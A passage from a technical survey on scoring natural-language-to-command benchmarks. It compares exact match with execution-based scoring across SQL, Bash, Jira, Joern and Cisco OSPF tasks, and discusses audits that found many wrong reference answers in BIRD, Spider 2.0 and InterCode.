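| Literal translation | 89.3% | 99.3% |
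| Long explanation | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Short phrase | 26.4% | 35.7% |
| Paraphrase without Jira's terms | 17.1% | 22.7% |

The highest scores come from different models. The weakest models failed mostly because they wrote invalid queries, while the strongest failed mostly because their valid queries returned the wrong issues or none.

Some of the failures on short phrases and paraphrases aren't the models' mistakes, because some requests omit conditions and some reference queries follow arbitrary conventions. In the follow-up by Murali and colleagues, one such convention, searching titles for "bug", accounted for 41% of the failures on paraphrased requests. So execution accuracy also marks some reasonable queries wrong, and the true recall of exact match on Jackal may be lower than the estimate above.

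The follow-up tested nine models, most of them newer, on 1,000 Jackal requests. Their average execution accuracy was 62.5% when they wrote a query in one attempt and 64.4% when they could run queries and revise them. GPT-4o, which was in both tests, rose from 58.9% to 64.3% with the same prompt, so the smaller set of requests was probably a little easier. The increase from the earlier average of 51.7% to 62.5% therefore exaggerates the progress.

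### Filling in a form instead of writing a query

Another way to reduce false negatives is to stop the model from choosing how to write the command. *Less Is More* tested this with Joern, a program that turns source code into a searchable graph. The benchmark has 20 tasks about two Java projects, such as tracing how a user's input reaches a database. Four open-weight models each attempted every task three times.

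When Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the queries itself, 16 of its 60 attempts (26.7%) were identical to the reference, and 26 (43.3%) returned the same result as the reference. Exact match therefore marked 10 of those 26 attempts wrong, so its recall was 62%. The 10 queries searched the graph by a different route from the reference.

In a second version of the test, the model filled in a form in JSON. To trace input to a database query in a method called `processOrder`, it would enter:

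- the type of query: data flow
- the start: a parameter of `processOrder`
- the end: a call to `execute`
- the columns to show: the code and its line number

An ordinary program then turned the form into a query. The program always writes the same query for the same form and removes some differences between forms, such as the order of filters, so two models that make the same choices produce identical text. This is canonicalisation done in advance, since the model can't introduce a different spelling. The paper reports that the gap between exact match and matching results was smaller with the form, but it doesn't give the new exact-match score.

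The form also made the answers better. Qwen's share of matching results rose from 43.3% to 58.3%, almost entirely because matches on data-flow tasks rose from 7 of 21 attempts to 15. The form has separate fields for the start and end of a flow, so the model only has to identify them and doesn't have to write the code that connects them.

But the form raises exact match only if the references are in the same style as the program's output. The rule-based generator in *text2ql* also writes queries in a fixed style, but none of its correct queries matched the references. In *Less Is More*, the form's program was written to cover the benchmark's tasks, so a close fit with the references is unsurprising.

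A form can also create new failures. The two small models in the study, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, produced a usable form in only 65% and 53% of attempts. Their share of matching results still rose slightly, from 31.7% to 35% and from 30% to 35%. No model, however good, can handle a request that the form has no fields for.

These results come from a small test. Three attempts at the same task are not independent, so the 10 false negatives could come from as few as four tasks. The direction of the error is clear, but the 62% recall is a rough estimate for one model.

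### Four ways to configure a router

Routers keep a routing table, which lists the networks they can reach and where to send data for each. They can build this table by exchanging information through a protocol called OSPF. On a Cisco router, the administrator selects which interfaces (the router's connections) take part in OSPF.

Politis (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, gives the example of a router with four interfaces, whose addresses are 195.251.44.1, 195.251.45.1, 195.251.46.1 and 195.251.47.1. This command enables OSPF on all of them:

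```
network 195.251.0.0 0.0.255.255 area 0
```

The second group of numbers is a wildcard. A 0 means that the corresponding number in an interface's address must match, and 255 means that it can be anything. The command therefore covers every interface whose address starts with 195.251. (An area is a group of routers and networks within OSPF.)

Politis lists four ways to enable OSPF on these interfaces, including one that names each interface on a separate line. Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, with identical texts scoring 1. That version and the command above score only about 0.55, and they would score 0 on exact match.

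All four versions have the same effect on this router, but that could change if someone adds an interface. The table shows whether each version would enable OSPF on three possible new addresses.

| Configuration | 195.251.48.1 | 195.60.1.1 | 10.0.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `network 195.251.44.1 0.0.0.0 area 0`, plus a similar line for each of the other three interfaces | no | no | no |
| `network 195.251.0.0 0.0.255.255 area 0` | yes | no | no |
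| `network 195.0.0.0 0.255.255.255 area 0` | yes | yes | no |
| `network 195.0.0.0 255.255.255.255 area 0` | yes | yes | yes |

The configurations are not semantically equivalent, so a canonical form shouldn't merge them. Whether they are all correct depends on the request. Only the version with the widest wildcard is sure to work if the user wants OSPF on every interface, including future ones, but the separate lines are safest if the user wants it on these four and no others. Running the commands on the current router would not reveal the difference.

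*Be Smart When Using the OSPF Network Statement* (2007), a post on a networking blog, recommends a network statement that covers every address if all of a router's interfaces belong to one area, unless there is a good reason to keep some out of OSPF. A reader warns in a comment that broad statements can be a security hole, because the router starts sending OSPF messages on any interface they cover.

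Other differences between OSPF configurations are easier to remove, and the router removes some of them itself. An administrator may type a subnet mask, such as 255.255.255.0, where the command requires the wildcard 0.0.0.255. According to *Subnet Masks in OSPF Network Statements* (2008), from the same blog, the router accepts the mask and stores the wildcard. The post jokes that this will save candidates in Cisco's practical exam, because the automatic grading program will find the expected text. A benchmark could likewise compare the configurations that the router stores instead of the commands that the models write.

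A custom rule for this conversion could change what a command does, because 0.0.0.0 and 255.255.255.255 are both valid as masks and as wildcards, with opposite meanings. A rule that inverted every mask could turn a statement that applies to one interface into one that applies to all of them.

The order of the statements sometimes matters too. Suppose one statement puts every interface in area 0 and another puts addresses from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.3.255 in area 1. On older Cisco software, the first matching statement decided the area, so swapping the lines could change the result. *Network Statements in the OSPF Process Are No Longer Order-Dependent* (2006) reports that newer versions handle the overlap properly. A canonical form that sorts the statements is therefore safe only for the newer versions.

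Cisco's *Enabling OSPFv2 on an Interface Basis* explains that an administrator can also enable OSPF from an interface's own settings with `ip ospf area`, without any `network` statement. To compare the two methods, a scorer would need to know every interface's address as well as the commands.

### Comparing what the routers learned

Because correct configurations can look so different, Politis compared routing tables instead of commands. The test setup had six Cisco routers, three in each of two separately run networks. The routers were to use the routing protocols OSPF within each network and BGP on the link between the two. Politis configured all the routers by hand in an emulator and saved their routing tables as the reference.

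Politis then gave three free chatbots the same short request and network diagram, and copied their first answers into the routers. Each router's score is the Jaccard overlap between the networks in its reference table and those in the table that the chatbot's configuration produced.

The calculation leaves out networks directly connected to a router, because those appear in its routing table without any routing protocol. That leaves six networks for each router to learn.

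| Chatbot | Two border routers | Four inner routers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Le Chat (Mistral Medium 3) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

ChatGPT's configuration worked completely, but exact match would have marked it wrong because it used different commands from the reference to enable OSPF and added router IDs. Gemini's border routers didn't pass the routes they learned through BGP to OSPF, so the inner routers never learned about the four networks on the other side. Le Chat's configuration passed no routes between the two protocols, and each router learned only one of its six networks.

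The test used one network and one answer per chatbot, so it is weak evidence of which chatbot configures routers best. It does show that a functional measure can accept a correct configuration that looks different and still detect serious mistakes.

The measure can also give too high a score. Politis simplifies the formula to the number of networks in the chatbot's table divided by the number in the reference table, assuming that a chatbot's configuration never adds a network missing from the reference. If a router learned five of the six correct networks and one wrong one, the simplified score would be 6/6, or 1, although the Jaccard overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

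The score also doesn't depend on which protocol a router used to learn about a network. Le Chat's configuration wrongly enabled OSPF on the link that was meant for BGP. Politis counts this among the causes of the missing networks, which is surprising because two routers that both run OSPF on a link normally learn more networks that way. If the routers had exchanged routes over OSPF, the configuration could have scored 1 even though the user asked for BGP. A `network` statement that covers every address would also wrongly enable OSPF on that link if it were used on either border router, though it was correct for the router with four interfaces.

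## Wrong reference answers and unclear requests

A correct command also fails when the reference command is wrong, and converting both commands to a canonical form cannot fix this. Audits of popular benchmarks have found many wrong references, along with requests too vague to have a single right answer.

### Why a wrong reference does double harm

A wrong reference fails correct commands and passes those that repeat its mistake. If a share *w* of the references is wrong, a model's exact-match score is

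score = (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *b*

where *a* is how often the model matches the right references and *b* is how often it repeats the wrong ones. With 30% wrong references, a model that never makes a mistake scores 70%. A model that matches only 80% of the right references but repeats half of the wrong ones scores 71%.

A model can learn such mistakes through fine-tuning, for example from the faulty STILTS commands. A model trained on the test set itself may reproduce a wrong reference word for word, so a match with a very odd reference is a sign of memorisation.

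Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, found evidence that a fine-tuned system had learned habits from its training data. They took 102 Spider questions that both this system and one based on GPT-4 had failed, and judged the systems' queries and the reference queries without knowing which were which. They accepted 67.3% of the references, 25.5% of the fine-tuned system's queries and 81.6% of the GPT-4 system's. The fine-tuned system made certain mistakes, such as mishandling ties, as often as the references did.

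The result calls for some caution because Pourreza and Rafiei had built the GPT-4 system themselves. The 67.3% is also a poor estimate for Spider as a whole, since questions that two systems fail are more likely than others to have a bad reference answer.

### The audit of InterCode's Bash commands

InterCode's Bash test contains 224 pairs of requests and commands, selected by hand from NL2Bash. Each pair comes with a prepared system for running the command. Westenfelder and colleagues checked every pair by hand and rejected 113, just over half.

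| Fault | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Request only | 17 |
| Reference command only | 24 |
| Environment only | 18 |
| Request and command | 29 |
| Command and environment | 3 |
| Request, command and environment | 11 |
| Duplicate of another pair | 11 |
| **Total** | **113** |

A faulty request describes an impossible task or leaves out necessary information. A faulty command doesn't run or doesn't do what the request describes. A faulty environment lacks something the command needs, such as a file or a program.

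In total, the reference command was at fault in 67 of the 224 pairs (30%), the request in 57 and the environment in 32. Of the 57 pairs with a faulty request, 40 also had a faulty command. Duplicates are a milder problem because they only give some tasks extra weight. A fault other than duplication affected 102 pairs (46%).

Westenfelder and colleagues repaired 82 pairs and removed the 11 duplicates and 20 pairs they couldn't fix, which left 193. They then wrote new pairs from Bash tutorials and books. They report 117 new pairs and a total of 300, although 193 and 117 make 310. Creating and checking the final test set, which includes a second correct command for each request, took over 100 hours, or at least 20 minutes per request. Westenfelder's *Dataset Card for InterCode-Corrections* includes notes on each error, so other researchers can check the verdicts.

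The published dataset, *NL2SH ALFA*, still contains mistakes despite this careful work. Its two commands for "list open files" are `lsof` and `lsof -P -i -n`. The `-i` flag restricts the list to network connections, so the second command leaves out ordinary files.

### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) is the most thorough audit of SQL benchmarks. It covers 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's 1,534-question development set. It also covers Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider that has 547 questions but public reference queries for only 121.

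The audit had three steps:

1. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model examined each item. It wrote small queries to check parts of the reference, ran them on the database and reported any problems.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every item that the agent had flagged. If they disagreed, the whole team of four discussed it.
3. The researchers looked for the same kinds of error in other questions about the same database. For BIRD, they also added errors from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

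The researchers confirmed 228 of the 274 items the agent flagged on BIRD, and 70 of the 79 it flagged on Spider 2.0-Snow. The later checks raised these totals to 263 and 76. An item can have more than one fault.

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't follow the question | 77 | 37 |
| Query misinterprets the database | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
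| Ambiguous question or unclear output format | 78 | 18 |
| **Items with at least one fault** | **263 of 498 (52.8%)** | **76 of 121 (62.8%)** |

Many of the mistakes in reference answers are easy to make and hard to notice. One Spider 2.0 question is about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The reference swaps the coordinates, so it retrieves the weather in north-western Ukraine. A BIRD question about a database of game cards is "What percentage of cards without power are in French?" The reference returns 13% because it counts a card once for each language it appears in. Counting each card only once gives 48%.

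The headline rates include ambiguous questions, whose reference answers may be reasonable. Subtracting every item with an ambiguity leaves at least 185 BIRD items (37%) and 58 Spider 2.0 items (48%) with some other fault. These rates are still very high for data that researchers use as an answer key.

Other audits of BIRD found fewer errors:

| Audit | Items checked | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
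| Arcwise | 498 from Mini-Dev | 32% |
| Jin and Zhu | The same 498 | 53% |
| Jin and Zhu | 100 random items from the development set | 48% |
| *SALUS* (2026) | 200 random items from the development set | about 34% |
| *MCI-SQL* (2026) | The full development set | about 27% |

*SALUS* describes a tool for detecting errors and tests it on a random sample plus 109 known errors. It reports faults in 166 of the resulting 298 items, but this is not an error rate for BIRD because the known errors were added deliberately. The 34% is the rate for the random sample alone, assuming all the known errors were genuine.

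Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an error. If a question asks for the oldest client and two clients are equally old, a query can return one or both. *SALUS* counts a reference as wrong if it returns only one account when several qualify. But BIRD's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, announced in 2023 that both ways of handling ties were valid.

In September 2023 the BIRD team checked its whole development set and fixed every error it found, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%. Later auditors still found faults in at least a quarter of the items. In November 2025, after another full review, BIRD (2025) released a version with revised questions and queries. The Spider 2.0 team also updated its reference queries that autumn. Jin and Zhu audited the older versions, so the error rates they reported don't describe the current ones.

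### Running the commands doesn't cure a bad reference

BIRD, Spider 2.0 and InterCode run the generated command and compare its result with that of the reference command. If the reference is wrong, its result is usually wrong too. A model that gives the correct answer to the card question, 48%, fails because the reference query returns 13%.

A wrong reference sometimes returns the right result by luck, and a correct query then passes under execution scoring but fails under exact match. But the reference's result can also be wrong in small ways that have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) gives the example of a BIRD question that asks which user added a bounty to a post. The reference returns the post's title as well as the user's name, so a query that returns only the name fails.

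To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 reference queries, the text of 19 questions, and 17 of the notes that BIRD provides with definitions and formulas. They also fixed a column description and added data to the databases for six questions. Then they tested 16 publicly available systems on the original and corrected versions. The table shows seven of the systems, with ranks in brackets. The middle column shows results with only the reference queries corrected.

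| System | Original | References corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 69% (13) | 71% (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 71% (7) | 69% (11) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 75% (3) | 68% (13) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 75% (3) | 81% (1) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 80% (1) | 81% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 70% (10) | 75% (5) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 58% (15) | 52% (16) |
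| **Average of all 16** | **62.4%** | **70.4%** | **70.5%** |

Correcting only the reference answers produced almost all of the average gain. Also correcting the questions changed how the systems ranked but barely affected the average.

The changes in rank look more dramatic than they are, because ten of the 16 systems originally scored between 56% and 62%, and a few questions could move a system several places. GSR fell nine places although its score rose by two points. But CHESS's gain of 19 points is far too large to be chance, and the correlation between the original and corrected rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* reports a similar reversal on BIRD, where simple prompts without examples beat more elaborate methods once the references were corrected.

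In the same results, wrong references also led to a correct query being failed and an incorrect one being passed on the same question. Five of the references that had wrongly failed CHESS left out the keyword `DISTINCT` when counting, so they could count the same thing more than once. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, had left it out too on two of those five questions and was marked correct. After the references were corrected, CHESS passed both questions and SFT CodeS-15B failed both.

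The agent found such errors fairly cheaply, at $0.44 per BIRD item or about $220 for all of Mini-Dev, though people still had to check its reports. It missed 23 of the 161 errors that Arcwise had found. Like KaliBench's human review, the method depends on a model disagreeing with the reference, so it is weakest when both make the same mistake.

### Requests with several right answers

An unclear request causes trouble even if the reference is a sensible answer to it. One of Jackal's short requests is "Stale new features", meaning requests for new features that nobody has touched for a while. It doesn't say how long a while is. Frank and colleagues give the reference as

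```
updated<=-90d AND issuetype in ("New Feature")
```

A model could just as reasonably write any of these:

| Condition on the date | Meaning of "stale" | Accepted by exact match |
|---|---|---|
| `updated<=-30d` | No update for 30 days | no |
| `updated<=-60d` | No update for 60 days | no |
| `updated<=-90d` | No update for 90 days | yes |
| `updated<=-180d` | No update for 180 days | no |

These queries mean different things, so a canonical form must treat them as different. Running them doesn't help either, because a query with a shorter period will normally return more issues.

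A request can also leave unclear which column or field it refers to. Pourreza and Rafiei describe a question about the names of car makers, in a database with one column for short names ("Ford") and another for full names ("Ford Motor Company"). On Jackal, "version 6.5" can mean the version in which a bug appeared or the one that will fix it. Murali and colleagues attribute 31% of the failures on short requests to not specifying whether to search titles or descriptions.

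Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote Spider's reference queries to return all tied results and group rows unambiguously, which changed 206 of the 1,034 queries. When they scored the rewritten queries against the originals, 81.6% passed exact set match and 92.3% passed when the results of running them were compared. A model that always handled ties and grouping this way could therefore lose about 18 points under exact set match without making a mistake.

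Some requests have no correct command. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering (2026)* describes a BIRD question that asks how many products had been discontinued, which the database doesn't record. The best response is to tell the user so, but that would never match a stored query. The paper drops the question.

### Three remedies and their costs

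The simplest remedy is to write fuller requests. "New features with no update in the last 90 days" makes the period clear. Such requests are less realistic, however, because people don't usually talk that way. Jin and Zhu's correction of a question about the slowest driver in the French Grand Prix lengthened it from 19 words to 38. The new version specifies that all years count and that the answer should be the driver's ID. A test made of such requests measures how well a model translates complete instructions, which is only part of what an assistant has to do.

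Rewriting questions can also add mistakes. In July 2025 the Spider 2.0 team clarified 71 of the 121 questions with public references. By Jin and Zhu's count, this lowered the share of faulty items only from 66.1% to 62.8%, or four items, and introduced new errors in six. One revised question defines the percentage of motorcyclist deaths as deaths divided by collisions, which could exceed 100%.

Another remedy is to store several references, one for each reasonable interpretation, as Pourreza and Rafiei suggest. This works well for the car makers, where there are only two columns to choose from, but badly for "stale", because nobody can list every reasonable number of days. A benchmark could accept any period between, say, 30 and 365 days, but someone would have to choose those limits for each request. Every extra reference also takes time to write and can be wrong, as the `lsof` example shows.

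The third remedy is to let the model ask clarifying questions. If it asks how many days count as stale and the user answers "60", the request has one right answer again, and exact match can score the final command. The BIRD team calls ambiguity an inherent feature of natural language and plans to add a setting in which models can ask for clarification.

Access to the database is no substitute for asking the user what a request means. When Murali and colleagues let models run their Jira queries and revise them, accuracy on short requests rose by only 3.9 points, from 43.4%, and the average time per query across all requests rose from 4.8 to 32.4 seconds. Running a query can reveal that a version number doesn't exist, but not what the user meant by "stale". The researchers instructed the models to make reasonable assumptions instead of asking questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much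 asking would have helped.

A benchmark that lets the model ask clarifying questions is harder to build, because it needs a complete version of each request, hidden from the model, and a person or program to answer from it. The test becomes easy if a program reveals too much, and unfair if it misinterprets a question. The scoring also has to count the questions, or a model could do well by asking about every detail, which would irritate a real user.

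### When guessing the convention is part of the skill

One could defend short requests on the grounds that people always leave things out and a good assistant fills the gaps with the usual choice. If the technician says "Run pump 2 at 5 for ten minutes", asking for the unit would waste time, because under the manual's convention a rate without a unit is in ml/min. A reference answer with that unit is fair, and a model that writes `l/h` is wrong.

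The reply holds if the convention exists outside the benchmark and the model has access to it. The pump's default unit meets both conditions if the model has the manual. "Stale" would meet them if a company defined it as 90 days and the model had access to the definition or to earlier queries that used it.

Jackal's example doesn't meet this standard. The query came before the request, so no user ever used "stale" to mean 90 days. A model could learn Jackal's arbitrary choices by training on its other examples, but that would only teach it how Jackal's references were made. Some references for "bugs" even go against the usual convention of selecting issues of type Bug.

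Benchmark makers can test for a convention by showing several competent users the request and everything else the model will see, then having each write a command independently. If nearly all of them choose 90 days, it is reasonable to expect a model to do the same. If their answers range from 30 to 180 days, the request needs one of the three remedies. Even when the convention is strong, a model shouldn't guess silently if a wrong guess would do serious damage. A user can easily rerun a search that covered the wrong period, but may be unable to recover "old" files that a command deleted.

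## Scoring by running the command

Execution-based scoring avoids most false negatives caused by notation, because it compares what two commands do instead of how they look. A benchmark that ran `pump 2 -d 10 -r 5` and the technician's reference command on a simulated pump would get the same result from both, without needing a list of aliases. The procedure has five steps:

1. Prepare two identical environments, with the same files, programs and settings.
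2. Run the reference command in one and the generated command in the other.
3. Record what each command printed and what it changed.
4. Give a score of 1 if the two records agree, and 0 otherwise.
5. Restore both environments before the next request.

The score depends on what the benchmark records. For the technician's request, it has to record the pump's rate as well as the volume delivered.

### InterCode's three checks

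Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, applied this procedure to Bash. Each command runs in a Docker container, an isolated Linux system that a program can build from a written recipe. Afterwards, InterCode compares three things:

- which files each command added, changed or deleted, according to Git
- the contents of the files that both commands changed, using MD5 hashes (short fingerprints that are the same for identical files)
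- the text that each command printed

Git then restores the original files. The three checks produce a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.34 × *s* + 0.33 × (1 − erf(*d*)) + 0.33 × *f*

Here *s* is the similarity of the printed texts, measured with TF-IDF, which compares the words they share and gives rare words more weight. *d* counts the file changes that only one of the two commands made. The function erf is 0 when *d* is 0, about 0.84 when *d* is 1, and almost 1 for larger *d*. *f* is the share of files changed by both commands whose contents agree, or 1 if the commands changed no files in common.

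Suppose a user wants to add a line to `notes.txt` and display the file. The model's command does both correctly but leaves a temporary file behind. The printed text and the contents of `notes.txt` match the reference, so *s* and *f* are 1, but the extra file makes *d* equal to 1. The score is 0.34 + 0.33 × 0.16 + 0.33, or about 0.72. InterCode counts a task as solved only if the score is 1, so this command fails.

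The partial scores are hard to interpret. If the request is to count the files in a folder, the reference command changes nothing, so a command that also changes nothing but prints something irrelevant gets 0.66. Yang and colleagues describe the weights as arbitrary. The share of solved tasks is more useful.

The checks also miss some changes. Git records whether a file is executable but not who may read it, and it ignores empty folders. Some of InterCode's requests are to set a file's permissions, so a command that leaves a private file readable by everyone could pass in place of one that restricts it to its owner.

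Restoring the environment can also introduce errors. Westenfelder and colleagues found a bug in InterCode's reset script that let the folder structures of the two environments diverge. The two commands then start from different states, and a correct command can fail because of changes left by an earlier one.

A benchmark can instead include a test for each request and run only the generated command. *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin, 2024) does this for 125 requests. Its tests accept several ways to create a 512-kilobyte file, such as `truncate -s 512k data.dat` and `head -c 512K /dev/zero > data.dat`. They also rejected a plausible but incorrect command for counting the lines in a project's C files.

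The command runs `wc` on all the files and uses `awk` to add up the numbers that `wc` prints, which are the number of lines in each file and then a total. The sum includes the total, so the answer is twice what it should be. But `wc` prints a total only when it counts more than one file, so in a test folder with a single C file, the command would give the right answer and pass.

### One database or many

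The usual measure for SQL, execution accuracy, has the same weakness. It runs the generated query *y* and the reference *r* on one database *D*:

*c*(*y*, *r*) = 1 if *y*(*D*) = *r*(*D*), and 0 otherwise.

Two different queries can easily return the same result from a small database. This reference, adapted from Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, finds people who are at least 34 and have "Alice" in their name:

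```
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'
```

The table shows what this query returns from three databases with two rows each, and what it returns if a model leaves out one of the conditions.

| Rows in the database | Reference | Without the name condition | Without the age condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (34), Bob (28) | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Alice (34), Carol (51) | Alice | Alice, Carol | Alice |
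| Alice (34), Alicent (20) | Alice | Alice | Alice, Alicent |

Both wrong queries pass on the database with Bob, but adding the other two exposes both mistakes. Test-suite accuracy therefore accepts a query only if it returns the same result as the reference on every database in a set.

Zhong and colleagues built such sets for Spider's 1,034 development questions without looking at any model's output:

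1. Make small changes to the reference query, one at a time, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, changing 34 to 35 or dropping a condition. This gave 94 altered queries per reference on average.
2. Fill databases with random data, including values from the reference and near misses such as 35 and "aAlicegg".
3. Keep a database only if it separates the reference from an altered query that no earlier database had separated.

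A set of databases that detects all these small changes will probably detect a model's mistakes too. The researchers tried 1,000 random databases for each schema and kept an average of 42 per question. Those databases distinguished more than 99% of the altered queries from their references, and many of the rest were equivalent to the reference.

The researchers then rescored 21 systems. On average, 6.5% of all queries passed when run on Spider's original databases but failed the full test suite. On the hardest questions, 11.0% did. Execution accuracy on the original databases still ranked the systems almost exactly as the test suite did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation for Spider's official exact set match was only 0.40, but rose to 0.91 once the researchers made it check `JOIN` conditions. One database is therefore adequate for comparing systems that differ widely in accuracy,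 though it overstates how accurate they all are. Later work suggests that official test databases still overstate accuracy. *SpotIt* (2025) searches for a database on which two queries return different results. It found one for 207 queries that it reports had matched their references on the official test databases.

The test suite took 75.3 minutes to run on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes for the original databases. Generating it took about a week on 16 processors. The extra running time may be unnecessary, because testing on a single random database produced the same verdicts on these 21 systems as the full suite. Most of the benefit seems to come from data designed to expose mistakes, rather than from the number of databases.

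Test suites can still pass a wrong query or fail a reasonable one. A query for dogs younger than average returns the same results as one for dogs no older than average unless some dog is exactly the average age, which is rare in random data. Random data can also break rules that hold in real life. In a database of basketball games, "team A won" and "team A scored more" should pick out the same games, but a random database may contain a game that A won with fewer points, which would make a reasonable query fail.

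The published Spider results also deliberately ignore errors in values. To compare fairly with exact set match, Zhong and colleagues replaced the values in each generated query with those from the reference in every possible way, and accepted the query if any version passed. The query with `cylinders > 8` could therefore pass here too.

### Deciding whether two results agree

Even on the right database, a scorer needs rules for comparing results. InterCode's SQL test is strict about order. If the reference returns two rows and a model's query returns the same rows in reverse, the score is 0, even if the question doesn't ask for a particular order. A query that swaps a name column and an age column also scores 0.

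*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) reports three versions of execution accuracy. The strictest compares the results as they are, another ignores column order, and the most relaxed also allows extra columns. Reporting all three shows how much of a low score comes from formatting. Allowing extra columns makes sense for a question such as "Who is the oldest person?", since a user would hardly mind getting the age as well as the name. It is less suitable if the result goes to a program that expects a single column.

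Empty results can make wrong queries look correct. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that many different wrong queries return nothing from a sparse database, so they all match a reference query that returns nothing. Jackal avoids this problem by including only queries that returned at least one issue.

### Twelve ways to compare Bash commands

Westenfelder and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of scoring methods for shell commands. Each of their 300 requests had two correct commands, which gave them 300 equivalent pairs. To get 300 non-equivalent pairs, they shifted the column of second commands by ten rows, pairing each first command with a command for a different request. A good method should accept the equivalent pairs and reject the others.

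Seven methods were tested on the text of the commands, and five of them were tested again with the output from running the commands. Accuracy here is the share of all 600 pairs that a method judged correctly.

| Method | Text only: precision | Recall | Accuracy | With execution: precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| NLC2CMD score | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
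| TF-IDF | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Embedding model | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The NLC2CMD score is the one that Agarwal and colleagues used in their competition, based only on programs and flags. For a command with one program, the score is −1 if the program is wrong. Otherwise it is

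½ × (1 + (2 × shared flags − distinct flags) / larger number of flags).

The equivalent commands `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` show why the flag-based score has such low recall. They share no flags. Together they use three distinct flags, and the longer flag list has two, so the score is ½ × (1 − 3/2), or −0.25. Westenfelder and colleagues required 0.75 for a match.

Running the commands raised accuracy for every method tested both with and without execution. TF-IDF with execution, which is how InterCode compares printed text, still rejected 35% of the equivalent pairs, because two correct outputs can use different units or layouts. GPT-4 did better because it received the request, the commands and their outputs together, so it could recognise that two numbers in different units answered the same question. It accepted about 273 of the 300 equivalent pairs and only about three of the non-equivalent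 pairs.

The precision figures, however, make the methods look much better than they are. Shifting the rows pairs a command for disk usage with one for, say, renaming files, and almost any method can tell those apart. Real mistakes are usually closer to the right answer, such as `ls -r` in place of `ls -R`. The embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning, was more accurate without running anything than InterCode's method was with execution. It could do this largely by recognising whether two commands concern the same topic, which would do little to help it detect a wrong flag.

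The recall figures are more informative, but they depend on how different the researchers made their second commands. Correctly rejecting a faulty pair, such as the two `lsof` commands, also lowers a method's recall. A better test would use wrong commands that models wrote in response to the same request and have people judge each one.

The imperfect recall also affects the scores of the models that Westenfelder and colleagues tested. They scored these models using execution with the embedding model, which accepts 83% of correct alternatives. A model that always gave a correct answer might therefore score only about 83%, if its answers differed from the references as much as the second commands do. GPT-4o scored 74%, about 9 points below that.

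### Outputs that change and effects that nobody records

Comparing outputs relies on a correct command giving the same output each time. Commands that print the time, list running programs or contact a server can give different output on each run. This happens even more often with database queries that call a language model.

*The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan et al., 2026) gives the example of counting a film's positive reviews. The reference query has a model "determine if" each review is positive and counts 9. An equally good query uses the prompt "Is this review positive?" and counts 11, including all 9 from the reference. Execution accuracy rejects the second query because the counts differ. It accepted only 36% of correct queries on Google's BigQuery and 25% on ThalamusDB, a research system. The percentages imply 9 of 25 and 3 of 12 queries, so the rates are rough, but the problem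 is serious.

To solve this, they split each query and run the ordinary SQL part with the AI condition switched off, which gives a stable result. A language model then judges the two parts separately, with access to the results. This method accepted all 25 correct queries on BigQuery and 11 of 12 on ThalamusDB.

Some effects are stable but hard to detect. Agarwal and colleagues point out that in a folder containing only text files, a command that deletes everything and one that deletes only text files both leave the folder empty. On a user's computer, the first command could destroy important files. Adding files of other types to the test folder could expose the difference, much as a test suite adds rows to a database.

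Other effects occur outside what the benchmark monitors. Vo and colleagues found that their container software didn't track changes to the test user's home folder, so they wrote a script to record them. A command that sends a file to another computer may leave no trace on the original machine.

Scoring strictly by a command's effects has the opposite problem, because it can reject correct commands. Vo and colleagues failed one that numbered the lines of `file.log` but saved the result in a new file instead of printing it. They also failed one that calculated the date 90 days from now but stored it in a variable. Whether these are false negatives is debatable, because a user who wanted to see the answer would have to take another step.

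### Commands that are unsafe, impossible or expensive to run

Running a model's commands can be dangerous. Some of the models that Vo and colleagues tested suggested deleting a user account or using `rm -fr`, which deletes folders without confirmation. Containers limit the damage, and as a further precaution the tests ran with few privileges outside the container.

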